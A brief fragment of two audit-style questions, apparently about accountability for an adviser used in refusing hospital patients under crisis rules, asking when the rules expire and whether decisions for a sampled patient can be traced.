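- When do the approval and the crisis rules expire?
- For one refused patient picked at random from the log, can the hospital show what the adviser advised, who decided, and what the family heard?
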